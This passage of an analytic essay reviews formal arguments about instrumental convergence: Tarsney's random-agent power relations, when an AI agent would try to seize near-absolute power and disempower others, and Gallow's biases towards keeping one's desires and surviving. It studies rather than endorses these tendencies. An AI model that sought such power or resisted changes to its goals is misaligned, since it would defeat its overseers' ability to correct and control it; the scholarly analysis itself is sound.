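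The agent assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses the lottery with the highest expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Unlike Turner and colleagues' agents, which collect a reward at every step, Tarsney's agents care only about the final outcome, and they can rank the possible outcomes in any way.

To represent ignorance of an agent's goals, Tarsney supposes that chance picks its utility function. He places three conditions on the probabilities:

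1. **Symmetry.** Swapping the utilities of any outcomes gives a utility function that is just as likely.
2. **Regularity.** Every region of possible utility functions, however small, has some probability.
3. **Non-uniformity.** The probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero, since such an agent would have no goals.

He calls this kind of agent a random agent. He deliberately makes no further assumptions, such as an even spread of utilities between 0 and 1.

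Tarsney then distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. Suppose a random agent must choose between two positions, one ranked above the other. The ranking is *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher one, and *absolutely* convergent if it chooses the higher one with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every set of probabilities that meets the three conditions.

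### Four ways to have more power

Tarsney's simplest relation is *inclusion*, which is set inclusion applied to lotteries. Suppose one agent can choose the hospital or the school, and another can choose the hospital, the school or the bridge. A random agent that likes the bridge best will prefer the wider choice. One that likes the hospital or the school best will be indifferent and pick a position at random. Leaving aside agents that like two projects equally, a random agent picks the wider choice with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. Inclusion is therefore strictly convergent, but it is not absolutely convergent because the extra lottery may be of no use to the agent.

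*Interiority* is more demanding. The lotteries over three projects form a triangle, and each corner makes one project certain. A position gives more power if its lotteries surround all those of the other position. Suppose one agent has to accept probabilities of 1/3 each, while another can raise any project it likes to 1/2 and leave 1/4 for each of the others. The second position raises expected utility from 1/3 to 1/2 for an agent that wants only the hospital, and from 2/3 to 3/4 for one that wants anything except the bridge. Every agent that isn't indifferent between all the projects does better, so interiority is absolutely convergent.

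These two results may sound trivial, and Tarsney discusses Gallow's complaint that one can make power useful simply by defining it that way. He replies that we can also learn something about risk from the results. The agent that wants only the hospital would accept up to a 1/3 chance of getting the worst project to gain the stronger position, because 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. The agent that wants anything except the bridge would accept up to a 1/9 chance.

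He also uses the results to explain some familiar examples of instrumental convergence. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, so it has only one lottery. If it survives, it could presumably get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has others as well. An agent that acquires free information can still act as it would have acted without it, so it loses no lotteries. Tarsney admits that both arguments are idealised, and that money and computing power fit the pattern less well. Real choices nearly always rule out some lotteries, so inclusion and interiority will rarely rank an agent's actual options.

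He therefore tries two relations that ignore which outcomes an agent can influence. *Permuted inclusion* lets us relabel the outcomes of one position before checking whether the other includes it. By symmetry, a random agent is equally likely to prefer a position or its relabelled copy, and adding lotteries to the copy cannot make it worse. The relation is therefore weakly convergent. But it isn't strictly convergent, as one of Tarsney's examples shows when we apply it to the three projects:

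| Position | Hospital | School | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, only lottery | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| B, one lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| B, another lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping the hospital and the school turns A's lottery into one of B's two lotteries, so B gives more power by permuted inclusion. But only agents that prefer the school to the hospital would want B's other lottery, and they would have chosen B without it. Agents that prefer the hospital choose A, so a random agent is equally likely to choose A or B.

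*Permuted interiority* requires the larger set to surround the relabelled copy. Suppose position C has fixed probabilities of 0.6 for the hospital and 0.2 for each of the others. Position D starts with 0.6 for the school and 0.2 for each of the others, but lets the agent move 0.1 from any project to any other. An agent that wants only the hospital will choose C, where it gets 0.6 rather than 0.3. An agent that values the hospital at 1, the school at 0.95 and the bridge at 0 will choose D, even though it slightly prefers the hospital. By moving 0.1 from the bridge to the hospital, it gets 0.87 in D, compared with 0.79 in C. Because of agents like this, more agents favour D than C. Permuted interiority is therefore strictly but not absolutely convergent.

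### Protecting against the worst or favouring the best

All four relations leave some pairs of positions unranked, and Tarsney's fifth proposition shows that this is unavoidable. The proof is easiest to follow with four outcomes, so suppose the town might also get a harbour. In the *veto* position, the agent can rule out any one project, leaving each of the other three with a probability of 1/3. In the *boost* position, it can raise any one project's probability to 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6.

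| What the agent wants | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Any project except one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Either of two projects | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Only one project | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tarsney calls agents that like most outcomes easy to please, and those that like very few hard to please. An easy-to-please agent chooses the veto to protect itself against the one project it dislikes, while a hard-to-please agent chooses the boost to make its favourite more likely. In general, an agent prefers the veto if its second and third choices are together worth more to it than its best and worst.

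In one possible population, 99 agents in 100 are content with any project except one, and each project is the exception equally often. The remaining agents have utilities spread evenly over all the possibilities. At least 99 per cent of this population choose the veto. In another population, 99 agents in 100 want only one project, each project is the favourite equally often, and at least 99 per cent of the population choose the boost. Both populations meet Tarsney's three conditions.

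A complete ranking must place the veto above the boost, below it, or level with it. Placing the veto higher gives the wrong prediction for the hard-to-please population, and placing the boost higher gives the wrong prediction for the easy-to-please one. Placing them level predicts even odds, which is wrong for both. No formula can avoid these errors, because the two positions are the same in both cases and only the agents differ.

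Different formulas rank the two positions differently. One measure Tarsney considers is the highest probability that the agent could give a set of outcomes, averaged over every possible set. With four projects there are 16 such sets, and both positions score 31/48, or about 0.65. Averaging over utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the simplest version of POWER, gives 0.6 for both. Empowerment is higher for the veto, at about 0.42 bits compared with 0.21 for the boost. Heitzig and Potham's measure, with an exponent of 2 and each project as a separate goal, is higher for the boost, at 0 bits compared with −1.17 for the veto. But if the goals are to get any project except a particular one, their measure is higher for the veto, at 2 bits compared with about 1.47 for the boost.

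Tarsney concludes from this result that any notion of power derived from first principles, without information about how agents get their goals, must be either incomplete or non-predictive. That is, it either leaves some positions unranked or gives a complete ranking that can't be used to predict what a random agent is likely to do. The proof doesn't rule out using a complete measure for another purpose, such as checking whether a robot has left a person with enough choices.

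Little information is missing in this example. We could predict an agent's choice between the veto and the boost if we knew whether it is easy or hard to please, even without knowing whether it wants a hospital or a harbour. An observer might learn this from how agents with similar training behave. We could also predict how often agents make each choice by fixing the probabilities of their utilities. If each project's utility is independent of the others and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, for example, half of all agents will choose the veto and half the boost. Tarsney's three conditions are too weak to settle such questions because he wanted to assume only what ignorance justifies.

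### Absolute and near-absolute power

Tarsney makes an exception for *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can get its favourite outcome, whatever that is, so no other position is better for it. Absolute power is probably impossible in practice, but near-absolute power is nearly as attractive because small changes in probability change expected utility only slightly. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence will be more predictive if future AI agents have a good chance of achieving such power.

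He adds that an agent may not be tempted to seek power if its prospects are already very good or the drawbacks are very large. Suppose an agent in the four-project example can try to take over the whole decision. It gets its favourite project if it succeeds and its least favourite if it fails, so it should try only if its probability of success is greater than the expected utility it already has. A hard-to-please agent with the boost should try if that probability is above 1/2, while an easy-to-please one needs more than 5/6. An easy-to-please agent with the veto should never try, because it is already certain of a project it likes.

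Such an agent might turn down near-absolute power even if it were free. If that power delivers a chosen project with probability 0.95 and each of the others with probability 1/60, the agent would get about 0.98 from it, compared with 1 from its veto. So although absolute power is never worse than any other position, an agent's goals still affect whether the agent has a reason to seek it.

The probability of success depends heavily on other agents. Tarsney contrasts two cases. In one, an AI agent has superhuman abilities and a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. In the other, the agent is in a world much like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything similar, and seeking power usually carries great risks and rules out a quiet private life. He thinks we may learn little from instrumental convergence about agents in the second case. To use his exception, we therefore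 need to forecast how much stronger an AI agent will be than everyone who might resist it.

One agent can have absolute power without another having less. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that they would accept any topping one of them proposed, so each has absolute power over the pizza. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, nobody could have absolute power unless the others lacked the power to stop them. An agent seeking absolute power would have to disempower the others, at least partly. Tarsney leaves open exactly when seeking power requires this.

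He also leaves open what happens if agents dislike seeking power in itself. We can't be certain that an agent will take an action it might strongly dislike, so he thinks absolute convergence would fail. But he suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. Agents might then still be more likely than not to choose the more powerful position.

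To model such an aversion, outcomes must record how the agent reached them, so that a hospital obtained by seizing power counts as a different outcome from a hospital obtained without it. Two positions that result from different choices then have no outcomes in common, so neither can include or surround the other. Relabelling doesn't make surrounding possible, because each position gives probability zero to the outcomes that record the other choice. Only permuted inclusion can still apply, and it guarantees no better than even odds. Absolute power also becomes impossible, because an agent that has seized power can no longer get a hospital without having done so.

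Symmetry can still favour power in particular cases, as it did when the robot chose between shutdown and three rooms. But under symmetry, a hospital obtained by force is no less likely to be the agent's favourite than one obtained without it. Engineers who train a system to avoid seizing power are trying to make it less likely to favour the hospital obtained by force.

Tarsney remarks that even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent AI agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. This is true, but we cannot infer from a random draw of utility functions that the chance is that high. He says he has not argued that the goals of actual AI agents will be anything like random.

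### Gallow's agent with random desires

Gallow also assumed random desires, but he placed stronger conditions on them. He imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia and made three assumptions about how much she likes each possible world. Her expected liking is the same for every world. She is as likely to like a world a given amount more than this average as the same amount less. And how much she likes some worlds is independent of how much she likes others.

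These conditions exclude both the easy-to-please and the hard-to-please population. Easy-to-please agents like most projects slightly more than average and one far less, so their preferences aren't balanced around the average. If the four projects are the only outcomes, Gallow's conditions make Sia equally likely to choose the veto or the boost.

Gallow proved that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two one-off acts, even if only one of them gives her a great deal of money. But he also found three biases in her choices, which appear when she has more than two options or when one choice leads to another.

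She is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose she can choose between two acts with certain results and one that tosses a coin between two other results. The value of the coin toss to her is the average of how much she likes its two results, so it is less likely to be very good or very bad, and so less likely to be the best of the three. If her likings follow a bell curve, the coin toss is best about 30 per cent of the time and each certain act about 35 per cent. But Gallow saw no reason to think that gaining resources or technology generally leaves less to chance. Improving her own mind might leave more to chance, since she can't foresee what a cleverer version of herself would choose.

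In many decisions, she is also biased towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make her choose the first prize. Two of the three possible outcomes require keeping her desires, so if each outcome is equally likely to be her favourite, she should keep them two times out of three. The bias does not hold in every decision, because someone might offer to reward her for changing her desires.

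In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal is not failing to take the means to a goal it has, because by then it no longer has that goal. This seems right about a goal that simply lapses, but it is less convincing about Gallow's example, in which Sia decides whether to change her desires while she still has them, and can see that the change may keep her from getting the prize she wants.

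Gallow's other bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. If Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others, today's prize has only a one-in-ten chance of being the best, so she should usually wait. This resembles a bias towards power, but Gallow shows that it need not even lead her to protect her own life. Suppose she can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death and face the same choice again if she survives. More of her possible plans begin with roulette than with safety, so, other things being equal, she is much more likely to play if she commits to a whole plan at the start. Gallow also doubts that eliminating people would give Sia more choices, because other agents often force decisions on her.

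Roulette also leaves more to chance than safety does, so two of Gallow's biases favour opposite choices. When a commenter raised another case of this kind, Gallow replied that he had "no idea" which bias would be stronger. Another commenter on a draft of the paper, *Instrumental Convergence?*, argued that more control over the future would help with the vast majority of random goals, so most agents would gain power early and use it later. Gallow answered that he was not at all confident what would happen in that decision.

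The commenter's argument is compatible with Gallow's proof about pairs of acts. Suppose Sia has ten plans, nine of which begin with building a factory, and each plan is equally likely to be the best. In any pair, each plan is equally likely to be the better one, but she will build the factory nine times out of ten. Showing that real agents face such decisions, however, requires showing that most useful plans begin the same way.

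Gallow's assumption that Sia's likings are independent is also doubtful. An agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably like one with a million and one. If the nine plans that begin with a factory lead to very similar worlds, they count as roughly one plan, like the states of Dreamland, and the odds of building the factory may fall towards one half. Gallow invited anyone who objected to his probabilities to say which ones he should use instead. The answer matters because, with Tarsney's veto and boost, two populations that both fit his idea of ignorance make nearly opposite choices.

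Thorstad agrees with Gallow that showing that agents will seek power in a worrying way requires substantial assumptions about what they want. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a preprint on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (a method of training language models), similarly says that critiques such as Gallow's do not remove the safety concern but "change the empirical burden". It uses one language model to score another's answers on six kinds of task based on well-known examples of convergent goals. Such scores could show how often a trained model reasons in these ways, but to predict its choice between a veto and a boost, researchers would also have to measure how easy the model is to please.
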